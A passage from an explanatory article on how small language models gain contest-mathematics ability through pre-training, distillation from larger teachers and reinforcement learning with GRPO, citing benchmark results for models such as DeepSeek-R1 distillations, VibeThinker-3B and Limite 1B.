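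Full pre-training still added 20.8 points at 7B, using 180 times as many tokens as the fine-tuning. The short pre-training supplied 12.1 of those points, and at 14B it supplied 13.2 out of 15.8. The remaining 17.99 trillion tokens therefore added only 2.6 points at 14B, but 8.7 at 7B, 15.8 at 3B and 20.0 at 1.5B. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, the text term doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so extra text reduces the loss by the same amount at every size. On these contests, at least, a very large corpus seems to help small models most, which is what we would want if more text is to make up for fewer parameters.

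But some of the benefit may come from mathematics or better pages in Alibaba's corpus rather than from its size. Alibaba chose its 18 trillion tokens itself, while the 10 billion tokens came from DCLM, an open collection of web text.

Among the fully pre-trained models, model size made little difference. The 3B model came within 2 points of the 7B model, and the 14B model scored 3.1 points lower than the 7B, a gap of fewer than four problems out of 120. More than half of that gap comes from AIME 2024, where the score fell from 67.0% to 60.3%. Hassid and colleagues report a single peak learning rate (the setting for how far each update shifts the parameters) for all their training, and it may have suited the 14B model less well. Scores seem to have levelled off somewhere above 3B on this training material, but they may rise again well above 14B. In Yang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math family,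 the 72B base model scored 11 points higher than the 7B on MATH.

Hassid and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning merely brought out abilities that a model had acquired in pre-training, the models without pre-training should have failed. They conclude that fine-tuning on this scale mainly fits a model to the particular kinds of problem and answer that the tests contain.

The best evidence for this is that the models did very badly outside their own field. Hassid and colleagues trained a parallel set of models on programming problems, then tested each set on the other's subject. No mathematics model solved more than 0.4% of the programming problems, and no programming model solved more than 0.1% of MATH-500, even with full pre-training. Scores this low may have more to do with the form of the answers than with reasoning, since a model that had learned to answer every question with a program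 would score close to zero on MATH-500. Alibaba's 7B base model solved 61.8% of MATH-500 under the lenient marking, and it seems unlikely that training on programming removed all of that ability.

Memorised test problems don't explain the results. OpenMathReasoning excludes problems that closely resemble those in the tests, and it was published in April 2025, seven months before the HMMT round of November 2025. The 7B model without pre-training solved 23.3% of that round. It had learned methods that work on new contest problems, so "fitting the distribution" is hard to distinguish here from learning contest mathematics.

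The models "without pre-training" still learned from a large amount of text. During fine-tuning, they learned to predict the next token in 100 billion tokens of worked mathematics, comparable to the 164 billion in Minerva 8B's extra training. One could equally describe them as pre-trained only on solutions. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can do without most general text if it has enough text of the right kind. However, larger models with general pre-training had to write that text first.

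General pre-training also mattered more as the problems became harder. On MATH-500, the 7B model scored 79.5% without it and 93.6% with all of it. On the February HMMT round, the scores were 14.7% and 32.3%. Hassid and colleagues suggest that pre-training mostly provides a better starting point for fine-tuning, along with basic language, rather than specific knowledge. That fits the results at 7B and 14B but not at 1.5B, where the short pre-training lowered the score by 5.9 points.

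They caution that they tested only mathematics and programming, which need less knowledge of the world than most subjects, and that they stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Most developers now add reinforcement learning, which works only if the model already finds some correct solutions to reward. They still regard pre-training as critical.

### More text, better text or earlier text

Akter and colleagues' four models make it possible to separate some of these factors, because size and total text are the same for all. Two collections of questions and answers supplied the reasoning data. One was large and varied, with 336 billion tokens, 56% of them mathematical, and short answers of about 550 tokens on average. The other had only 1.2 million examples, but strong models had written their answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. One model trained on the large collection, one on the small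 collection, and one on both. Afterwards, all four went through supervised fine-tuning on the small collection. The scores are in per cent:

| Reasoning data in pre-training | MATH-500, base model | MATH-500 after fine-tuning | AIME 2024 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 69.9 | 8.1 |
| Small collection, long answers | 40.0 | 79.1 | 18.3 |
| Large collection, short answers | 68.4 | 87.5 | 35.2 |
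| Both | 59.6 | 90.9 | 41.9 |

Replacing a fifth of the general corpus with the large collection of mathematical text nearly doubled the base model's MATH-500 score, with the total held at 1 trillion tokens. Adding 14 trillion general tokens to an 8B model's training lowers its predicted loss by about 0.05, using the 2024 constants. The two effects are in different units, but a developer who cares about mathematics would clearly do better to change the mixture first.

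Akter and colleagues attribute the large collection's advantage to its scale and variety, but repetition may also be part of the explanation. A fifth of 1 trillion tokens is 200 billion, and the small collection's 1.2 million answers, at 10,000 tokens each, total about 12 billion. The second model must therefore have gone through the small collection about 17 times, while the third didn't complete one pass through the large one.

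Repeating text still helped. The model that trained on the small collection in both pre-training and fine-tuning beat the model that trained on it only in fine-tuning, and Akter and colleagues conclude that repetition across the two stages reinforces a skill. But this result compares repeated mathematics with general text, not with fresh mathematics. The model that pre-trained on the large collection, and so had the small one as new text in fine-tuning, scored almost twice as high on AIME 2024 as the model that repeated the small one. Fresh text looks better than repeated text here, although the two collections also differ in variety and answer length.

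**Quality.** The short, uneven answers were far more useful than the long, careful ones in pre-training, but less useful in fine-tuning. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the model from the third row on more of the large collection, it averaged 28.4% over GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. Doubling that material reduced the average to 23.5%. When they fine-tuned the same model on only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the collection, it averaged 61.0%. A likely reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model how to set out its answers. A model that has learned to answer in 550 tokens has little room to work through an AIME problem.

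The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for data quality, because its constants were fitted to one corpus. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that with better text, the best model for a given amount of compute has more parameters and fewer training tokens per parameter.

Akter and colleagues argue mainly that reasoning data belongs in pre-training, because later fine-tuning can't make up for its absence. When they doubled the fine-tuning for the model in the first row, its average over the four tests rose to 48.1%, still below the 50.5% of the weakest of the other three. The gap remained after a further stage of reinforcement learning, with the first model scoring 12.3% on AIME 2024 and the last one 45.2%.

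The result doesn't separate the effect of training on reasoning data earlier from the effect of training on more of it. The three models with early reasoning data were trained on about 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or roughly 50 billion tokens, so even doubling it gave the model without early reasoning data only about half as much as the others got in pre-training.

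Hassid and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning comes too late. Their 7B model had no pre-training and reached 42.7% on AIME 2024 through fine-tuning alone, five times the score of Akter and colleagues' first model, which was pre-trained on a trillion tokens. The two experiments used different training material and model designs, but Hassid and colleagues also fine-tuned more intensively, with about 100 billion tokens and a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 60 times the rate in the other experiment. Heavy fine-tuning may replace much of the early reasoning data, which light fine-tuning probably can't do.

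Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1B mathematics model on 237 billion tokens, including many reasoning traces. In *Limite 1B*, they cite similar evidence for introducing the traces this early.

### Over-training

If a large corpus helps small models most, developers have reason to train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900. But Springer and colleagues found that very long pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune.

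Springer and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers had saved copies throughout its training on 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Although the model had kept improving with more training before fine-tuning, the final copy did worse after fine-tuning than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on school science questions. On their general tests, it dropped to the level of a copy with half as much training. They call this decline catastrophic overtraining, and in OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

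To find the cause, they pre-trained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Longer training therefore makes a model both better and more fragile. At first the improvement outweighs the added fragility, but it slows down while the fragility keeps growing, so beyond some point more training makes the model perform worse once noise is added. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, though less randomly, and it produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate limits the damage but can also limit how much the model learns from the new material.

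Springer and colleagues proved a version of this for a very simple network with two linear layers of width d. It learns a series of features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose the nth feature has strength σₙ and each parameter then receives noise with variance γ². Learning that feature changes the loss of the disturbed network by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

Once σₙ is smaller than 2dγ², this quantity is positive, and learning the feature makes the disturbed network worse. Late features are weak, so learning them brings little benefit, but each one adds something else that the noise can disrupt.

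In the test most relevant to mathematics, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their 30-million-parameter models on GSM8K, with the learning rate chosen to suit that task. Longer pre-training eventually made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting general web text, but the researchers don't report that it made them worse at GSM8K. If this holds for larger models, over-training would reduce a mathematics model's general ability before its mathematical ability.

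The decline from too much pre-training may not affect an 8B model at current corpus sizes. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7B OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens, though they leave open whether one would appear with more. If the threshold rose in proportion to the number of parameters, 2.5 trillion tokens for a 1B model would correspond to 20 trillion for an 8B model, somewhat more than Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Alibaba used far more tokens per parameter for its smallest models. Qwen2.5 1.5B had 12,000, and after Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned it, it still scored twice as high on the contests as the version with 10 billion tokens. They tried no amounts in between, so the model might have scored even higher with less pre-training.

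## What does a small model gain from a larger model's solutions?

In the experiments by Hassid and colleagues and by Akter and colleagues, small models became good at contest problems by training on solutions that stronger models had written. This kind of training, called distillation, has become the main way to teach small models long reasoning, according to the literature review in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026). If most of an 8B model's contest score is due to a teacher many times its size, it is harder to treat the score as evidence about small models.

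### Copying and matching

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Collect problems with known answers.
2. Have the teacher write a solution to each.
3. Discard the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
4. Train the student to reproduce the rest, token by token.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the same loss as in pre-training:

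copying loss = −Σ ln S(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token that the teacher wrote at position t, and S(yₜ) is the probability the student gave it. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its text has another option, which is to train the student to match all of them. The loss at each position is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

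matching loss = Σ T(v) × ln(T(v) / S(v)), summed over every possible token v

T(v) is the teacher's probability for the token. Suppose the teacher is solving the last-digit problem from the first section and has written "the last digits repeat in a". Three words could come next, and by chance the teacher writes "pattern".

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from copying | Push from matching |
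|---|---|---|---|---|
| cycle | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| pattern | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0 |
| loop | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Training pushes each word's score, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. Copying sets a target of 1 for the word on the page and 0 for the others, so it pushes "cycle" down, although that is the teacher's most probable word. Matching uses the teacher's probabilities as targets and pushes "cycle" up. The losses are −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 for copying and 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50 for matching. If the teacher wrote the sentence many times, "cycle" would appear in 60% of the versions, and the average push from copying would equal the push that matching gives with one example.

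Most developers still train the small model to copy the larger model's solutions rather than match its probabilities. Kajitsuka and colleagues give two reasons: companies with closed models often withhold the probabilities, and different families of models split text into different tokens.

### Grading the student's own attempts

In both methods the student practises on text the teacher wrote, but in a test it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch. The student writes the attempt, the teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token, and each token gets the grade

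ln T(yₜ) − ln S(yₜ)

Training makes tokens with a positive grade more probable and tokens with a negative grade less probable. Averaged over many attempts, this reduces the KL divergence with the two models' roles reversed. Suppose the student writes that dividing 50 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, giving the "3" a probability of 0.6 where the teacher gives it 0.02. The grade is ln(0.02 / 0.6) ≈ −3.4, which heavily penalizes the token where the solution goes wrong. Reinforcement learning on checked answers would give the whole attempt a reward of 0 without locating the mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single reward supplies a fixed amount of information per attempt, while token grades supply more as the attempt gets longer. However, the grades measure agreement with the teacher, so a teacher that makes the same mistake will reward it.

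Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compared copying with on-policy distillation on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The teacher had 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. These are average scores, in per cent, over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the two HMMT rounds of 2025:

| Student | Before | Copying | On-policy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 59.7 |
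| 4B | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 59.7 |

The smaller student gained three times as much from on-policy distillation as from copying. Both students remained far below the teacher, although the 4B student does more computation per token than the teacher, which has 3 billion active parameters.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Distillation of long reasoning traces became popular in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also describes six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 of its outputs. About 600,000 of these examples involved reasoning, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), and the rest covered writing and other general tasks. The students went through the examples two or three times, with supervised fine-tuning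 only. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, 64 votes | MATH-500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 |

The 7B and 8B students easily beat two of the leading general models of 2024. The students wrote much longer traces, but giving GPT-4o more attempts did not close the gap, since voting over 64 answers raised its score by only four points. The 7B student started from Alibaba's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, and the 8B student from Meta's general model, Llama 3.1 8B. They scored only about five points apart on the AIME, so distillation worked without a separate stage of mathematical pre-training.

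Size still mattered when the training data was the same. The 70B Llama student was trained on the same 800,000 examples as the 8B one and scored almost 20 points higher on the AIME, though it started from a version that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 79.8%.

In May 2025 DeepSeek updated R1 and distilled the new version, R1-0528, into Alibaba's Qwen3 8B base model. DeepSeek reported that the distilled model beat Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B by 10 points on AIME 2024 and matched Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. AI Toolbox's *DeepSeek R1* lists the scores as 86.0% for the distilled model and 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. The distilled model trailed R1-0528 by 5.4 points on AIME 2024, but by 11.2 on AIME 2025 (76.3% to 87.5%) and 17.9 on the February 2025 round of HMMT (61.5% to 79.4%).

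Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the student 63.7% on AIME 2025, more than 12 points below DeepSeek's own figure. Differences in test settings may explain the gap, but they also make the 10-point lead over Qwen3-8B less certain. *DeepSeek R1's Update Leads All Open Models* notes that DeepSeek did not disclose the fine-tuning data or methods, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training to check.

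### Distillation or direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek had trained R1 largely through reinforcement learning, so a developer could try the same on a small model instead of training it on a larger model's solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods directly, but at 32B. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after distillation. At 7B, reinforcement learning of similar length brought Qwen2-Math 7B to 22.3%, far below the distilled model's 55.5%, but this comparison is less direct because the distilled model had a newer and better base.

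Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) provides better evidence near 8B. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used two of them, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, to teach the smaller ones. The students first learned to copy the teachers' answers, then went through on-policy distillation. Alibaba also tried reinforcement learning in place of the second phase for the 8B student. With reinforcement learning, the student reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). With on-policy distillation, it reached 74.4% after 1,800. Distillation also raised pass@64, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, which suggests that the student could solve new problems as well as being more reliable on those it could already solve. Alibaba later used the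 same two phases for its small vision models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

Distillation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning, though. Yang, Liu and colleagues also trained their 4B model directly with reinforcement learning, on the same 57,000 problems they used for distillation. It averaged 46.0% over the four contests, while the copy that learned on-policy from the 30B teacher averaged 42.6%. They don't compare how much compute the two runs used. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's teachers were much stronger than the 30B model, which may be why distillation did better in their experiments.

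### Choosing the problems and solutions

DeepSeek didn't release its 800,000 examples, so several groups built open collections to replace them. The most systematic study is *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), which describes the OpenThoughts collections. It reports more than 1,000 experiments that changed one step of the data-building procedure at a time. Each experiment produced 31,600 examples and used them to fine-tune the same student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model already tuned to follow instructions.

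The choice of problems made the largest difference. With R1 as the teacher throughout, the average score on three mathematics tests ranged from 38.6% with the worst source of mathematics problems to 58.8% with the best. It didn't seem to matter whether people or a language model wrote the problems. A language model generated those in the best source, and people wrote those in the runner-up, which scored 58.5%. Drawing on many sources gave worse results than using the best one or two. Within a source, a good way to pick problems was to have a cheap model answer them all and keep those with the longest answers, presumably because those problems were harder.

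Discarding wrong answers, the third step of the usual procedure, did not help. When Guha and colleagues had a GPT model check the mathematics solutions and kept only those that passed, the student scored 61.4%. It scored 64.8% with a random selection of the same size and 65.6% with the full set, which was twice as large. This may be because checking removes more solutions to hard problems than to easy ones, and a long solution with a wrong answer can still contain many useful steps.

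Several solutions to the same problem were about as useful as solutions to several different problems. Guha and colleagues settled on 16 solutions per problem, which lets a developer make the collection 16 times larger without finding new problems. This result fits the example of "cycle" and "pattern", where many solutions together reflect the teacher's probabilities fairly accurately, while a single solution distorts them.

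OpenThinker3-7B was trained on a scaled-up version of the recipe, with 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them mathematical. It scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 42.7% on the February 2025 HMMT round. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 51.3%, 38.0% and 25.0% on the same tests, although it had started from a specialist mathematics model. Better examples therefore raised scores by 15 to 18 points for a student of the same size.

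Hassid and colleagues used OpenMathReasoning, a collection more than twice as large as the one used to train OpenThinker3-7B, but their fully pre-trained 7B model scored about the same on AIME 2024. Although the training settings differed, the similar scores suggest that quantity matters less once a collection holds around a million good examples.

### When the teacher is too strong

In Guha and colleagues' experiments, the best teacher was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of their tests, by up to 23 points. The student model's average over all subjects was 2.6 points higher with QwQ-32B as the mathematics teacher than with DeepSeek-R1.

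Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, had found a related effect and traced it to the student's size. They fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH and averaged the scores over five mathematics tests. In one comparison, a reasoning model wrote long solutions and an ordinary model of the same size wrote short ones. In the other, a 72B and a 3B model wrote the solutions. The table gives the difference in points for the students between 1B and 14B, with a positive number where the long solutions or the larger teacher worked better:

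| Student | Long minus short solutions | 72B minus 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |

Student models of 3B and below did worse with long solutions than with short ones, while those of 7B and above did better. A large teacher was a problem only for the smallest students. An 8B model therefore appears just large enough to benefit, though the differences at 7B and 8B are small in three of the four cases.

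Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the knowledge to follow the long solutions, because a 1.5B model with mathematical training had less trouble than a general one of the same size. A 3B student did best on a mixture, averaging 45.9% with one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4% with only short solutions and 40.3% with only long ones.

In 2026, Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment and also measured the students' scores before distillation, which Li and colleagues had not done. In most cases distillation had lowered the scores, so the comparison between teachers largely measured how much each one lowered them. Kajitsuka and colleagues also objected that Li and colleagues had kept only the problems both teachers solved, which removes one of a strong teacher's main advantages, its solutions to hard problems.

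The damage probably comes more from these particular experiments than from distillation in general. Alibaba had already trained the student models extensively, so training on 7,500 MATH problems could add little. Guha and colleagues raised the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model from 15.0% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 by training it on their 1.2 million examples.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then ran a fairer test on 15 kinds of reasoning puzzle, using every correct solution from each teacher. Distillation now usually helped. On eight of the eleven puzzles where it did, the smallest students still learned more from the smaller teacher, but long solutions put them at a disadvantage on only two of ten. Where one teacher was much better at a puzzle, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. Most of that benefit came from having more correct solutions, not from better reasoning in them. The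 tests were small and did not include mathematics, so they weaken the earlier finding but do not overturn it. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, from November 2026, still lists as established that small students learn better from short solutions and don't always gain from the strongest teacher.

Even when a student model is large enough to learn from long solutions, the extra length may not help. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) trained two 12B models on 242,000 problems with solutions from either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. R1's solutions averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. The better model scored 83.3% on AIME 2025 with either teacher, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. It wrote 7,980 tokens per attempt after learning from gpt-oss, compared with 20,179 after learning from R1. Students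 learn to match the length of their teacher's solutions as well as the methods, so training on longer solutions increases the compute needed for every later answer.

### Borrowed ability

A distilled model's score arguably depends on the large model behind it, so the score is weak evidence of what 8 billion parameters can achieve alone. DeepSeek's early work supports this. Before R1, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models of 32B and above.

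The student model has no access to the teacher during a test, and the teacher's solutions can't contain the answers to problems that didn't yet exist. AIME 2025 took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, and the distilled 7B model still solved 38.0% of it in Guha and colleagues' tests. When DeepSeek tested GPT-4o, it solved an average of 2 of the 15 problems in an exam paper, or about 13%.

If an 8B model can solve new contest problems after distillation, then 8 billion parameters are enough to hold the methods for solving them, and earlier models of that size failed for lack of training. But the result doesn't show that a small model could have discovered those methods without a large one.

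The distinction affects what a small model costs. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on training R1 from its base model, including about $10,000 (5,000 GPU-hours) on creating fine-tuning data. A developer who starts from published solutions avoids the cost of creating that data. But someone has to pay for the teacher first, so the tenfold saving in Alibaba's experiment applies only to a developer who already has one. Training more students from the same teacher spreads its cost.

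Distillation requires access to a teacher model. DeepSeek-R1's licence permits distillation, as SemiAnalysis notes, and anyone can download the model and read its probabilities. If future teachers weren't available on similar terms, developers of small models would have to rely on existing teachers or on reinforcement learning. The teacher doesn't have to be enormous, however. Limite 1B, by Prignano and colleagues, learned from VibeThinker-3B.

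Passing the teacher is harder than approaching it. Yang, Liu and colleagues managed it with a teacher of the same size, the 4B model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to an average of 46.0%. They used it to teach a fresh copy of the original 4B model, but set a target beyond the teacher's own probabilities:

target for v ∝ T(v) × (T(v) / R(v))^(λ − 1)

R(v) is the original model's probability for the token. When λ is 1, the target is the teacher's probability. A larger λ moves the target further in the direction that reinforcement learning moved the teacher. For example, if we use the student's column in the earlier table as the original model and set λ to 1.25, the target for "cycle" rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and the target for "loop" falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

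With that setting the student reached 48.0%, two points above its teacher. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%. Raising λ to 1.5 could make the results worse. When the teacher was the 30B model, the same method brought the 4B student to 45.3%, 14.4 points below its teacher. The student that passed its teacher was no smaller than the teacher, and the direction it followed came from reinforcement learning.

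## What does reinforcement learning on checked answers add?

VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B, two of the strongest small mathematics models of 2026, were trained by distillation and by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Limite's published results include scores after each training stage, so we can estimate what reinforcement learning contributed.

### A group of eight attempts

The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from Shao and colleagues' DeepSeekMath paper. It converts the rewards of 1 and 0 for a group of attempts at the same problem into advantages, using the formula that *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) sets out:

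advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

In the last-digit example from the first section, three of eight attempts gave the correct answer. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. An attempt's advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probabilities of its tokens.

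Because the formula compares each attempt with the rest of its group, a rare success counts for more than a routine one:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.05, and 8% when p is 0.01. Reinforcement learning therefore works poorly on problems that a model almost never solves, which may be one reason why DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7B model failed.

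GRPO also limits how far each token's probability can move, which is called clipping. Developers often update the model several times from one batch of attempts, because generating the attempts takes most of the computation. After the first update, the attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Once a token's new probability divided by its old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO stops using that token to push the model further in that direction.

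### Problems that the model solves half the time

VibeThinker-3B's developers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo gave extra weight to problems of intermediate difficulty. As Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *VibeThinker-3B*, their variant of GRPO multiplies the advantages in each group by

w = exp(−γ × D(p, 0.5))

Here p is the share of correct attempts in the group, D measures how far p is from one half, and γ sets how strongly that distance affects the weight. If D is the KL divergence from the previous section and γ is 1, a problem with four correct attempts out of eight has a weight of 1. The weight is 0.97 for three correct attempts and 0.73 for one or seven.

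Ordinary GRPO already puts more emphasis on problems that the model solves about half the time. If a fraction p of the eight attempts are correct, the absolute values of their advantages add up to 16√(p(1 − p)), which is 8.0 for a problem solved four times and 5.3 for a problem solved once. The extra weight reduces the 5.3 to 3.9.

In *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA dealt with the same issue by removing easier problems. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and used only reinforcement learning. Partway through, the model was solving 70% of the training problems in all 16 attempts, so it could learn nothing more from them. The researchers cut the collection from 46,000 problems to the 2,200 that the model solved no more than six times in 16. Further training on these raised its AIME 2024 score from 62.2% to 65.9%. It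 reached 64.4% when trained instead on a larger set that included much easier problems.

Over the whole run, the model's score rose from 55.5% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 and from 39.2% to 53.6% on AIME 2025. These gains of about 14 points come from reinforcement learning, since the starting model was already distilled. The run took a lot of compute, about 27,000 GPU-hours judging by the published time per step. Guha and colleagues' OpenThinker3-7B reached almost the same scores by distillation alone, so at this level a developer could get a similar improvement from either method.

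### VibeThinker-3B

Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model that Alibaba had designed for programming. Their training had four main parts.

**Supervised fine-tuning** had two stages. In the first, the model trained for five passes over a broad collection covering mathematics, programming, science, conversation and following instructions. Strong teacher models had written several solutions to each reasoning problem. The second stage used only hard problems, with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues kept a problem only if their earlier 1.5B model failed to solve it in at least three quarters of its attempts.

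During both stages, they saved copies of the model and looked for those that found the most correct solutions over many attempts, even if another copy did better with a single attempt. They then merged the parameters of the best copies for each subject. They wanted to keep a variety of methods available, since reinforcement learning can only reward a method that the model tries.

Xu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to mathematics first, then programming, then science. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. Before each phase, they removed problems that the model always solved or never solved.

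Xu and colleagues let their 3B model write up to 64,000 tokens from the start. Chen and colleagues had raised the limit in steps, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and found this better than starting at 16,000. Gradual increases had also worked for Xu and colleagues' 1.5B model, but at 3B a tight early limit taught the model to cut its reasoning short, and it never fully recovered. They suspect that a tight limit helps a model whose reasoning has many useless passages but harms one whose long reasoning is already good.

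A further phase of training in mathematics rewarded short solutions. If three correct attempts take 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, the formula changes their rewards from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The shortest now earns the most, but the average stays at 1, so correct attempts as a whole gain no extra advantage over wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues combined the results of the mathematics, programming and science phases through **self-distillation**. They collected correct solutions from the copies of the model saved after each phase and used them to fine-tune a single model. They prioritized solutions to which this model assigned fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those.

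**A last round of reinforcement learning** taught the model to follow instructions, such as requests for a certain format.

The finished model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026. Xu and colleagues compare only the finished model with other models, so we can't tell from their results how much of this score came from the teachers' solutions and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Limite 1B

Limite 1B is more informative because Prignano and colleagues tested it after every stage. Of the 237 billion tokens in its pre-training, 46% were problems with solutions, 19% were synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and lessons, and 35% were filtered web pages. They estimate that all its training except reinforcement learning took 1.71 × 10²¹ operations, a fifth of what Google used for the extra training of Minerva 8B. That figure excludes the computation used by the larger models that generated much of the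 material.

Prignano and colleagues next distilled Limite from 5.5 million solutions by VibeThinker-3B, totalling about 26 billion tokens. Limite learned to match the probabilities that VibeThinker-3B gave its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. A 32B model had written the better answers and a 0.6B model the worse ones.

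In the first two runs of reinforcement learning, Prignano and colleagues used groups of eight attempts and discarded any group in which the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. They used programs to calculate the answers to the problems they generated, because training against a wrong stored answer would have rewarded mistakes. To save time, they set learning rates at least ten times higher than usual, and in both runs the rewards eventually collapsed. They kept the copies of the model saved just before each collapse, after 213 and 179 updates.

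By then reinforcement learning had stopped improving the model, which was still weak in some areas of mathematics. Prignano and colleagues therefore added two short stages of supervised fine-tuning on those areas, using solutions from two newer Qwen models and from Limite itself, along with a few proofs. After each stage, they averaged the new parameters with the earlier ones to preserve what the model had learned from reinforcement learning.

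The third run, of 59 updates, used a second network, the value model, to evaluate individual steps. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but the value model estimates after each token how likely the attempt is to succeed. If the estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.3 at one line, that line receives most of the penalty.

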